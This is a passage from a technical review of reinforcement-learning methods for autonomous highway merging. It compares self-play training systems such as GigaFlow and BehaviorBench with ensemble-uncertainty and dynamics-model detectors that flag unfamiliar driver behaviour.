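Whether this works depends largely on the choice of D. If D includes drivers who would ram any car that enters their lane, the policy can do no better than stay on the ramp, but if it includes only mildly rude drivers, the policy improves little. Even with sensible limits on D, the task can still be hard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, swerving cars were hard for a plain network to handle even though it had apparently trained among them.

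Developers can apply the same idea to sensor readings. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to 1 m, they train the policy on whichever reading within that range leads to its worst decision. This guards against measurement errors but not against a follower who speeds up after the merge, because then the gap was measured correctly.

### Inferring what each driver will do

A policy can fail even in traffic that its training included, if its observations don't distinguish that traffic from other kinds. Suppose the reward is +1 for merging when the follower makes room, −1 for merging when it doesn't, and 0.2 for waiting. In one kind of traffic, 80% of followers make room, so merging has an average reward of 0.6 and is better than waiting. In another, only 50% do, so merging averages 0 and waiting is better. If a policy trains on equal parts of both and can't distinguish them, 65% of the followers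 it encounters make room. It therefore estimates the reward for merging at 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for waiting, and merges in both kinds of traffic. In the second kind, the follower doesn't make room in half of those merges.

Randomised training therefore works better when the policy also has a way to infer what kind of driver it is facing. Bouton and colleagues' cooperation filter and Kamran's separate predictor both do this by reducing a great variety of drivers to one or two hidden quantities, so the policy only has to learn what to do for each value.

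The filter handles drivers who fit none of its assumed types poorly. Its update uses only the ratio between the likelihoods of a movement under its two hypotheses, so a ratio of four has the same effect whether the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.05 or 0.0004 and 0.0001. In the second case neither hypothesis describes the driver, but the filter still favors one just as strongly. Adding a third driver type helps only if the designers anticipate the right one.

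### Giving rare cases more weight

Recorded traffic contains real human behaviour, but most of it is uneventful. Wu and colleagues list dense highway merges and aggressive cut-ins among the situations that recordings rarely contain. A developer can compensate by showing the policy the recordings of these situations more often. If one recorded merge in 1,000 involves a driver who closes the gap, giving it 50 times the weight raises its share of the training to about 5%. The policy then trains as though about one driver in 20 closed the gap, which makes it more cautious than the real frequency warrants. If the recordings contain only three such merges, the policy trains on the same three repeatedly.

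The same principle applies to simulated experience. Wu and colleagues pick stretches of driving in proportion to a priority,

pᵢ ∝ (Σ |Aᵢ,ₜ|)^α

where A is the advantage, as in PPO. With α = 1, a near miss whose advantages add up to 10 enters the training 100 times as often as a quiet stretch whose advantages add up to 0.1. To offset the resulting bias, each stretch also receives a weight (N·pᵢ)^(−β), where N is the number of stretches. At β = 1 this weight cancels the extra frequency exactly. The near miss then has no more influence on the average update than under uniform sampling, and the benefit is that the computer wastes less time on stretches with nothing to teach. At lower values of β, near misses keep some extra influence. Wu and colleagues raise β as training goes on.

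Test drives with a human supervisor are another source of rare cases, because each takeover, or disengagement, marks a scene that the policy may have handled badly. Supervisors also take over for reasons unrelated to the policy, so a developer first has to filter out those cases. The developer can then rebuild each remaining scene in a simulator, vary the speeds and gaps, and train the policy on the variations. The recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the supervisor had not stepped in, so the simulator's driver model has to generate those reactions, which are the most important part of the scene.

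### One network with many driving styles

All these methods need someone to specify the drivers, record them or set limits on how hostile they can be. Self-play avoids much of that work because copies of the policy supply the traffic, which improves as the policy does. The danger is that the policy never trains with drivers that behave differently from it.

Reward conditioning is the main way to make training traffic more varied. Each simulated driver receives its own set of reward weights, for example a high or low penalty for collisions. The network takes those weights as an extra input, so a single network can learn a range of driving styles. A driver never observes the other drivers' weights, so it has to be ready for any of them. The best-known example is GigaFlow, a simulator and training system built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and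 colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Some of its simulated drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

A smaller system modelled on GigaFlow shows how the weights affect driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Drivers earn 0.25 for each waypoint they reach and lose C(1 + 0.1v) in a collision with another vehicle, where v is the speed in m/s and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 0.9 loses 1.8, more than it earns for seven waypoints, and its drive ends. A driver with C = 0.05 loses only 0.1, less than half the reward for one waypoint, and can carry on, so it has much less incentive to leave room for other vehicles.

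Randomising the weights doesn't guarantee varied driving, so Sisask and colleagues checked whether it had worked. The collision weight, C, did affect how often vehicles collided. Pairs in which both vehicles had a C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a C below 0.1, whereas only about 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. The weight for leaving the road had much less effect. Above 0.25, drivers avoided the road edge equally well whatever their weight, so three quarters of the nominal range produced the same behaviour.

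### GigaFlow's results

GigaFlow's full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The simulator randomly stretched, sheared and flipped eight synthetic maps and placed up to 150 vehicles in each simulated world. The simulated drivers received noisy and incomplete observations. Training used no human driving data, yet zipper merges emerged in the simulated traffic.

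Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. CARLA has longer routes with rule-based traffic and scripted emergencies. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes built from recordings of real traffic. The policy outscored the previous best systems on all three, although each of those systems was trained or designed for its particular benchmark.

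For a merging policy, the most relevant feature of these tests is that the other drivers were unfamiliar. Variants of the IDM controlled the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax, and GigaFlow's training contained no IDM drivers. The policy still had only 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, or 0.4%. Its developers reviewed every collision and judged that in just five the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash. They attributed 104 to the IDM vehicles, some of which swerved straight into the ego vehicle, and 78 to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already in contact. They were judging their own system, but even the raw total is low. These results are the best evidence that varied self-play can prepare a policy for drivers that were not in its training.

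The paper's other famous figure, an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving (more than 3 million km) between incidents, is weaker evidence than it looks. As Sisask and colleagues point out, it comes from a self-play evaluation. The surrounding vehicles ran the same policy, so the figure measures reliability in familiar traffic. The distance and time also imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, far below the 90 km/h of the running example. In one GigaFlow test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one, but most of the evidence for GigaFlow concerns city driving.

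### The successors of 2026

TerraZero extends the approach by placing the self-play vehicles in scenes with IDM drivers, vehicles controlled by a rule-based planner, parked and crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians. Its maps come from real roads. On val14, the standard set of nuPlan scenes, the policy scored 94.19 out of 100, against 93.8 for GigaFlow. On InterPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to create rare situations such as accident sites and lane changes in dense traffic, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the previous best, a rule-based planner.

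These scores are evidence that wide training works for the situations it covers. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar drivers, because both tests use IDM-type traffic and TerraZero's policy had trained among IDM vehicles. Wu and colleagues attribute the InterPlan result to practice in similar scenes. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but 67.1 for progress along the route. It failed more often by not getting through than by crashing, and on a ramp, not getting through would mean running out of lane.

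Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, deal with another weakness of self-play. Copies of one policy can settle on habits that suit each other but not people, a problem that *SPACeR* (2025) also describes as a main obstacle to using such policies on real roads. The remedy is a small amount of human driving. A network first learns to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving and then stays fixed as an anchor, τ. During self-play, the policy π pays a penalty for departing from it, proportional to

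Σ τ(a) · ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

summed over the actions a. If the anchor would yield with probability 0.8 and the policy with probability 0.5, the sum is 0.19. If the policy would yield with probability 0.1, it rises to 1.36. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the reward makes it worthwhile.

In 10,000 scenes where the other road users repeated their recorded movements, the policy trained by self-play alone had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of scenes. The version with 30 minutes of human data had them in 0.7%, and its crashes tended to be milder. However, it left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, and the share of scenes completed without any failure was almost the same, at 96.8% against 96.7%. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the policies with human data had at-fault rates of 2.1% to 2.8%. Recorded drivers can't respond to the ego vehicle, so none of these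 figures measures how the policy copes with someone who reacts unexpectedly.

The same study illustrates how much the training traffic matters. Policies trained directly among the recorded vehicles had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with such vehicles, a lower rate than any of the self-play policies had. They collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when driving among copies of themselves.

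*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the merging task. Its policy drives cars and articulated lorries at up to 40 m/s, with a separate target speed and range of acceleration for each vehicle. Trained only in synthetic scenes, the policy succeeded in 96.3% of cases across 512 scenes from real highway recordings. However, it is designed to generate realistic traffic, not to drive an ego vehicle. Its collision penalty would need care in a merging policy, because only the vehicle at fault is penalised, and the one behind is usually judged to be at fault. A car that cuts in too tightly and gets hit from behind would escape the penalty. *SHRED* (2026) varies the type of road user, with separate dynamics and rewards for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

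The results for GigaFlow, TerraZero and the policy with human data all come from simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the transfer to real roads as an open question. Sisask and colleagues hope to run their policy on a real car in Tartu, but consider its collision rate too high. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts self-play policies to real-world observations and evaluates them in simulation and on real-world benchmarks. The published evidence for varied training doesn't include a trial of a learned merging policy on a public motorway, though a company may well have run one without publishing the results.

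### BehaviorBench changes the other drivers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, May 2026) challenges this optimism most directly. It argues that most driving tests use only IDM traffic, which is predictable and cooperative, and that a planner can do well on val14 with little more than lane following and collision checks. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, tests the same planner in the same scenes with different surrounding drivers. The criticism comes from within the field, since two of the paper's authors also worked on the study with 30 minutes of human data, and one of them also co-wrote the GigaFlow paper.

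BehaviorBench has eight kinds of traffic:

- IDM vehicles
- a self-play policy trained with PPO and a simple reward
- SMART, a model that learned to imitate recorded drivers
- recorded drivers who repeat their original movements
- a reward-conditioned policy in an aggressive, a normal and a cautious setting, and a mixture of the three

The main test set consists of 1,000 interactive scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Its makers scored the recordings on features such as crossing paths, nearby vehicles and short times to collision, and kept the highest-scoring ones. Most are dense urban scenes. Some include merges, but the set isn't a test of motorway merging.

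A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort, lane alignment and how well it stays centred. The table gives the averages, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two of the eight kinds of traffic. PDM, a rule-based planner, predicts that other vehicles will hold their speed, compares 15 possible trajectories and follows the best.

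| Planner | Score among self-play vehicles | Score among IDM vehicles | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy (PPO) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 22% |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 17% |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 27% |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 17% |
| Hybrid of PDM and PPO | 59.4 | 48.5 | 18% |

Every planner, including the self-play policy, does worse among IDM vehicles than among self-play vehicles. Overfitting to its training traffic could explain the self-play policy's drop, but PDM has no learned behavior to overfit and still loses 17% of its score. The IDM planner has the largest relative drop, even though it is driving among other IDM vehicles. The self-play policy loses the most in absolute terms, 12.8 points against about 5 for PDM, but it also started with the highest score. Much of its drop could be because IDM traffic is harder to get through in these scenes.

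A plausible reason is that self-play vehicles, unlike IDM vehicles, have learned to avoid collisions from any direction. They can brake or steer away when another car makes a mistake, which would help any planner driving among them.

The results with recorded drivers are better evidence that training traffic matters. These drivers, who can't react to anything, were the hardest traffic for the self-play policy, the IDM planner and the hybrid, and the second hardest for PDM. They were the easiest for SMART, the only planner trained on such recordings. If recorded traffic were harder in general, it would have been hard for SMART too.

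### What the collision rates add

Distelzweig and colleagues also tracked at-fault collisions during training. They saved copies of self-play policies at intervals up to 10¹¹ agent steps and tested each copy in the interactive scenes. Among self-play vehicles, the policy with the simple reward had a collision rate near zero throughout. Among IDM vehicles, its rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with training. The gap was even larger for a policy with a more elaborate reward that also covered comfort and lane alignment.

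This rules out some harmless explanations for the lower scores, such as slower traffic blocking the policy's way or sharper braking, because the policy was causing crashes. The results also suggest that more self-play of the same kind won't solve the problem, since the policy already had enormous experience by the end of training, nearly all of it with drivers like itself.

The collision rates still don't show whether the extra crashes happened because the traffic was unfamiliar or because it was harder to drive in. SMART also collided markedly more often among IDM vehicles and cautious ones. In 2020, Lubars and colleagues included a policy trained in the test traffic for comparison, but the main BehaviorBench results don't include one. If a policy trained among IDM vehicles had a near-zero collision rate in the same 1,000 scenes, the extra crashes would clearly come from the self-play training.

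GigaFlow provides a partial substitute. It was tested in Waymax on scenes from the same collection of recordings, with IDM controlling the other vehicles, and had very few at-fault collisions even though it hadn't trained among IDM vehicles. So a policy can apparently drive safely around IDM vehicles in most such scenes. The comparison is loose, because BehaviorBench selects the hardest scenes, the IDM variants differ, and GigaFlow's developers assigned fault by hand. Still, GigaFlow's result and the persistent gap during training together make overfitting the more likely explanation for a good part of the crashes.

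The Tartu policies show what such overfitting can look like. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road, with the same policy driving both. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the vehicle on the main road gave way. Hiding the line that marks the side road's duty to yield changed the outcome in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions with a copy of itself without learning which vehicle has priority. A merging policy trained to behave this way would act as if main-road drivers gave way more often than they do.

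The same policies could also get stuck. In CARLA, they sometimes moved out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The passing car and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff.

### Two ways to narrow the gap

BehaviorBench includes its own planner, the hybrid in the table. PDM drives by default. If all 15 of its trajectories would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The planner then simulates several of the policy's preferred actions for one second and carries out the one with the best score. In the interactive scenes, the hybrid beat the self-play policy in every kind of traffic except the policy's own, where the two scored almost the same.

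The hybrid belongs to a family of planners that constrain a learned policy, and it needs far less training than GigaFlow. However, it does not solve the problem of unfamiliar drivers. Its score was 18% lower in IDM traffic than in self-play, and it scored 43.2 on InterPlan, compared with 70.9 for TerraZero. Its checks also assume that other vehicles hold their speed. If a follower accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the predicted position is off by 0.75 m after one second and by 12 m at the end of PDM's four-second horizon.

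Advocates of varied training can answer with reward conditioning. The self-play policies whose collisions Distelzweig and colleagues tracked had fixed rewards, so all the drivers they trained with were rewarded for the same things. On this reading, BehaviorBench shows that self-play without deliberate variety is another form of narrow training. BehaviorBench largely accepts this and describes GigaFlow's method as highly effective, but objects that the method takes a huge amount of training and that someone still has to choose the distribution of reward weights.

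Training at this scale is fairly inexpensive. GigaFlow's developers put the cost at under $5 per million km, so the full 1.6 billion km would come to less than $8,000 at public cloud prices, not counting the work of building the simulator. But the scale may well be necessary. GigaFlow trained on over 10¹² transitions, about ten times as many steps as the longest BehaviorBench runs. The better of the two Tartu policies, which also used reward conditioning, trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500, and scored 96.35 on Waymax against GigaFlow's 99.16. The other had 630 years of experience and scored only 93.61, so the amount of driving doesn't fully explain the differences in score. The Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's and trained on a different map.

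A fairer test would run GigaFlow's or TerraZero's policy on BehaviorBench, with drivers that neither policy encountered in training. Wu and colleagues took some comparison scores from the benchmark's developers but did not run the full suite.

Choosing the reward weights is the harder problem, because they determine how the simulated drivers can differ. In the Tartu system, drivers vary in the weight they give to collisions, red lights, uncomfortable acceleration and being off-centre in the lane. All of them observe the road and choose a new action ten times a second, so no setting of the weights can produce a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds on a real motorway and, at 25 m/s, covers 50 m without responding to anything.

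## The case for using the policy's own uncertainty as the warning

Developers cannot vary the training traffic enough to cover every driver. They can also measure how well the training data supports each of the policy's estimates, so that the ego vehicle merges only where training included enough similar merges.

With this approach, nobody has to list the unfamiliar situations in advance or model the other drivers. The warning also applies to a particular action. A scene may be too unfamiliar for the car to merge safely, while the policy's estimate for slowing down is still reliable.

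### Why a single network gives no warning

A deep Q-network outputs one value per action, whether or not it trained on similar situations. The network in the earlier example trained only on gaps of 20–30 m, and it estimated a value of 0.40 for merging into a 10 m gap. An estimate of 0.40 based on ten thousand merges would look the same. A low value doesn't show that a situation is unfamiliar either, since it may be a well-supported estimate of a bad situation.

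An obvious remedy is to train several networks and compare their estimates. Each member of this ensemble starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the recorded steps. The members' estimates converge where data is plentiful and can differ elsewhere, but nothing forces them to differ. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of an environment in which every observed reward is zero. All the members may then predict zero everywhere, even in states that were never visited. Similarly, if obliging drivers let nearly every merge in training earn about 0.9, all the members might predict about 0.9 for a merge unlike any in training.

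A method called dropout needs less computation. It uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units on each pass, and the variation in the output across passes serves as the measure of uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that this variation stays the same if the training data is duplicated any number of times, so it doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates.

### Random networks that keep the members apart

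Their own solution adds a second network to each member. Member k estimates the value of action a in state s as

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β · pₖ(s, a)

where fₖ is an ordinary trainable network and pₖ, the randomised prior function, is a network with random weights that never change. The factor β sets how much the fixed network counts. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the data, so fₖ learns to compensate for whatever pₖ adds. Outside the data, fₖ has had no opportunity to learn this.

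In the following invented example, training included 25 m gaps but no 8 m gaps. The fixed part already includes β.

| | Fixed part | Trained part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m gap, member 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 25 m gap, member 2 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 8 m gap, member 1 | −0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 8 m gap, member 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The two members agree on the familiar gap and differ by 1.25 on the unfamiliar one. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, training members this way on suitably perturbed data produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that the data justifies. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

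The method was designed for exploration, where a learner uses disagreement to find things it hasn't tried, but a car in traffic can use the same disagreement to avoid them.

### A threshold and a fallback

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, turned this disagreement into a rule for driving. They measure it by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the members' estimates divided by their mean:

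c(s, a) = SDₖ[Qₖ(s, a)] / meanₖ[Qₖ(s, a)]

The car takes the action with the highest mean value among those whose c is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it uses a fixed fallback, which in this study is to stay in the lane and brake at 4 m/s².

Suppose four members rate two actions in an unfamiliar scene, and the threshold is 0.02:

| Action | Members' estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | c |
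|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 90, 70, 86, 74 | 80 | 8.2 | 0.10 |
| Slow down | 60.5, 59.5, 61, 59 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.013 |

Merging has the higher mean, but its c is five times the threshold, so the car slows down. If the estimates for slowing down had also been widely spread, the car would have used the fallback. In familiar traffic, the estimates for merging might be 81, 79, 80.5 and 79.5. The mean would still be 80, but c would be about 0.01, so the car would merge.

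Dividing by the mean inflates c when the mean is close to zero. A standard deviation of 0.8 gives a c of 0.013 when the mean is 60 and 1.6 when the mean is 0.5. With rewards such as +1 for a merge and −1 for a crash, many averages will be near zero. The team later used the variance of the estimates instead.

### Tests on a simulated highway

Much of this work in driving began with the 2020 study, which does not involve ramp merging. The ego vehicle is a 16 m truck and trailer, simulated in SUMO on a one-way, three-lane highway with 25 cars whose desired speeds range from 15 to 35 m/s. Once a second, the policy chooses one of ten combinations of acceleration and lane change. The ensemble has ten members. In ordinary traffic, c for the chosen action settled at around 0.01 after four million training steps, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02.

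They then staged scenes that training had not included. In one, the truck is travelling at 25 m/s, a vehicle has stopped 300 m ahead, and slower traffic blocks the next lane. A plain deep Q-network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's mean estimates favoured holding speed, which would also have caused a crash. But once the stopped vehicle came within the 200 m sensor range, c rose above the threshold and the fallback stopped the truck in time. Stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 78 m.

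In another scene, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The plain network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's mean estimates also favoured changing lanes, but c was above 0.025 for that action and about 0.015 for staying in the lane and braking gently. The truck therefore waited until the car had passed, then changed lanes.

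The study also tested several scenes with an oncoming vehicle. In these scenes, c was above 0.2, ten times the threshold, but the study reports no collision results for them, so they are evidence of detection only.

These results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often, because each collision comparison is a single staged scene. For the speeding car, c only narrowly exceeded the threshold, at about 0.025 against 0.02. In all of these scenes, one observation is enough to reveal the novelty, because the other vehicle's speed or direction is outside the training range.

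### Faster cars at an intersection

The same team's next study, *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021), reports collision rates for a simulated truck that must cross an intersection and give way to traffic on the other road. The crossing cars drove at up to 15 m/s in training, and the tests raised this limit in steps to 25 m/s.

Without an uncertainty check, collisions increased significantly as the cars got faster. A strict enough uncertainty threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but more episodes timed out with the truck still waiting. A vehicle that waited on a ramp would run out of lane. The fallback was also gentler than in the earlier study. The truck stopped if it could still do so before the intersection, and otherwise followed the policy.

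The check reduced collisions slightly even at the speeds used in training. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the members' estimates for them still differed.

The ensemble missed unfamiliar situations when it had too few members or too small a β, although neither setting had much effect on driving in familiar traffic. Developers could therefore deploy a policy that passes every ordinary test but has a detector that hardly works. Too large a β makes it hard for the trainable networks to compensate for the fixed ones.

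### Separating risk from inexperience

Disagreement between members measures epistemic uncertainty and says little about aleatoric uncertainty.

To measure both, the 2021 study has each member estimate a whole distribution of returns, where the return is the total discounted reward. The network takes a number τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the τ-quantile, the return that the outcome will fall below with probability τ. If Zₖ(τ) is member k's estimate for a given state and action, then

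epistemic uncertainty = variance over k of [average over τ of Zₖ(τ)]

aleatoric uncertainty = variance over τ of [average over k of Zₖ(τ)]

Take two members and four quantiles, with a return of 10 for success and −10 for a crash:

| Situation | Member 1 | Member 2 | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of such drivers yield | −10, −10, 10, 10 | −10, −10, 10, 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Nothing similar in training | 8, 8, 8, 8 | −8, −8, −8, −8 | 64 | 0 |

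Both actions have an average value of 0, but more training would resolve only the disagreement in the bottom row, because the outcome in the top row is random.

One intersection scene shows why the distinction is useful. A car approaching the intersection had slowed down behind another car that was turning off. The policy rated driving on as the best action because slow cars usually turned off too, but the lowest quantiles were negative because a few went straight on. The variance was 12, so any threshold below that would have kept the truck waiting and prevented a collision. With moderate thresholds on both kinds of uncertainty, the collision rate in familiar traffic fell from 0.9% to zero, and the average crossing time rose from 32 to 49 seconds.

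*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, May 2026) uses the same two quantities mainly to improve training. The policy learns in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights, using camera and lidar data. The ensemble members are separate output heads on one shared network, which saves computation. Each head estimates the quantiles of a distribution, and the worst part of that distribution is averaged. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of these averages across the heads, averaged over all actions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance within the worst part for the action the policy is about to take.

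When either quantity is high compared with its recent values, a rule-based expert drives for a few steps, and the policy learns from the result. The expert has full access to the simulator's state, but the policy drives alone in the tests. The expert's advice raised the share of successful crossings from 67.0% to 73.5% at the lower of two traffic densities and from 55.3% to 60.7% at the higher. Here uncertainty is used to help choose what the policy practises, so the results support the case for wider training as much as the case for a warning.

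Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a warning during driving, which made the car slow to a stop whenever aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on a validation set. Success at the lower density rose again, to 76%. The policy trained with an alternative measure of epistemic uncertainty reached 71% with this warning, below the 72.6% of the best version without it. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the warning responds to risk, not to unfamiliarity.

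### The same idea for policies that imitate

Some driving policies learn by imitating recorded drivers, so they have no value estimates to compare. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces robust imitative planning for these policies. Each member of an ensemble estimates the likelihood qₖ(y | x) that an expert in scene x would drive the trajectory y. The variance of ln qₖ(y | x) across members serves as the warning.

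The planner also uses the disagreement to choose a trajectory. Suppose three members give plan A log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −6, and plan B −3, −3 and −4. Plan A has the better average, but its worst score is −6, compared with −4 for plan B. A planner that maximises the worst score therefore picks plan B, to which no member assigns a very low likelihood. Unlike a fixed fallback, this gives the car a sensible way to continue.

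Filos and colleagues trained their models in one CARLA town and tested them on road features it lacked. On roundabouts, the worst-case planner succeeded in 42% of attempts, the version that averages the scores in 38%, and a similar planner with a single model in 20%. On hills, the averaging version succeeded in 97.5% of attempts and the worst-case planner in 87.5%. The ensemble clearly helped, but both planners that used it still failed in more than half of their roundabout attempts.

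The team also recorded the uncertainty 4 seconds before each of 50 crashes per method. The ensemble's variance was a useful indicator of the crash, but the single model's likelihood was not. However, the novelty in these tests was mostly in the road layout. Unlike a roundabout, a driver who is about to close a gap does not look unusual from the first observation.

### Predicting crashes from value estimates

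A monitor can also learn what the policy's value estimates look like before a crash. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does this for deep Q-networks without an ensemble. It divides the range of values into buckets and treats two states as the same if each action's value falls in the same bucket in both. With two actions and buckets 0.2 wide, a state with values of 0.31 and 0.55 is grouped with one with values of 0.38 and 0.41. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a crash from the groups of states that the episode has visited so far.

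In their highway test, which has three lanes and no ramp, the monitor learned from 4,000 episodes, including 222 with a collision. In 1,000 new episodes, it warned of 40 of the 59 collisions, on average about three time steps before they happened. It also raised 46 false alarms, more than half of its total.

This monitor predicts danger and does not detect novelty. It needs examples of crashes, which come from the policy's familiar traffic. When a pattern of values is new, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest either stopping the car or ignoring the pattern. In their experiments they ignored new patterns, because there were few of them and the predictions were still accurate. In novel traffic, ignoring them would discard the most direct evidence that something had changed.

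### When the members agree and are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the members can agree on a wrong answer. This is most likely when a scene looks ordinary and only the drivers' reactions have changed.

The two followers described earlier look the same as the ego vehicle merges, but one then brakes and the other accelerates. If every follower in the training traffic braked, all ten members would have learned from thousands of such merges, so they would all give merging a high value and c would be low. They would give the same estimates in front of the follower who accelerates, although the true value there is much lower. More members or a larger β would not help, because training makes the members agree wherever there is data. Longer training would tend to make them agree more closely on the wrong value.

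The ensemble measures how well the policy has learned the value of merging among its training drivers, not whether the current drivers behave like them. The quantile estimates have the same limitation. If no follower in training ever closed a gap, the distribution of returns includes no bad outcomes from that cause, so aleatoric uncertainty is low as well.

As the following vehicle accelerates and closes in, the observations become less typical and the ensemble members may well disagree, but by then the ego vehicle is already in the lane.

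Even then, the members may not disagree. Osband and colleagues note that, away from the training data, the predictions depend on how the networks and their priors generalise. The members in the highway study have the same architecture, and any two share about half of their training data, because each record is included in a member's data with a probability of one half. They could therefore extrapolate in similar ways.

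Adding past observations to the input might help. A follower who keeps accelerating would then produce an unfamiliar sequence, and the ensemble members could disagree about it. The 2020 highway policy receives only the latest observation, so its input would have to change, and the limits of short histories that Kamran found would apply.

Training the policy on a wider range of driver behaviour works better for some drivers. If 10% of followers in training close the gap, the quantile estimates include those bad outcomes and show the risk before the ego vehicle moves. This only works for kinds of behaviour that someone has put into the simulator.

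None of these studies tests the objection directly. In the 2021 intersection study, the crossing cars ignored the ego vehicle in both training and testing, so their reactions to it could not change. The case against value ensembles here therefore rests on what they compute, and it is strong. A value ensemble does not predict where the follower will be in half a second, so it has no prediction to compare with what the follower does.

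## The case for detecting changes in how other vehicles move

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the ego vehicle's action. In a merge, the next state includes the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. If the follower moves differently than predicted, the size of the error is evidence that its driver differs from the ones in training.

On this view, when a familiar scene develops in an unfamiliar way, a detector should check how the scene changes from one moment to the next rather than how confident the policy is. Bouton and colleagues' cooperation filter already forecasts each car's movement, but it keeps only the ratio of its two hypotheses' likelihoods. A dynamics-model detector uses the forecast error itself, which is large when a car's movement fits no familiar kind of driver.

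The error can also show up before the situation becomes dangerous. One second after the ego vehicle merges, the follower who accelerates at 1.5 m/s² is 19.25 m behind and closing at 1.5 m/s. This driver is already doing the opposite of what every follower did in training, but the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is still almost 13 seconds, which does not indicate danger.

### An ensemble that forecasts the next state

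In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) describe PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), a detector that later papers often compare with their own. They define OOD situations in reinforcement learning as severe changes to the task that alter its transition function. They treat sensor noise as a separate problem because it doesn't change how the environment behaves.

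To build the detector, they let the trained policy run in its training environment and record each state, action and next state. Five networks then learn from different random resamples of these records. For every feature of the next state, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

where s′ is the value that occurred. A network that often misses a feature by a wide margin lowers this loss by giving it a large variance. The variance therefore reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the five networks reflect epistemic uncertainty.

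In use, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and compares them with the real next state once it arrives. The score is

h = min over samples ŝ of [ (1/n) · Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)² ]

where n is the number of features. If h reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Because the score is a minimum, one good forecast among the thousand is enough for a transition to pass as familiar. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, the median and the maximum, and found that the minimum worked best throughout.

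A follower who brakes at 1 m/s² loses 0.1 m/s in a tenth of a second. Suppose six sampled changes in speed are −0.13, −0.12, −0.10, −0.09, −0.07 and −0.05 m/s. If the follower loses 0.08 m/s, the nearest samples are 0.01 m/s away and h is 0.0001. If it gains 0.15 m/s, the nearest sample is 0.20 m/s away and h is 0.04, which is 400 times as large.

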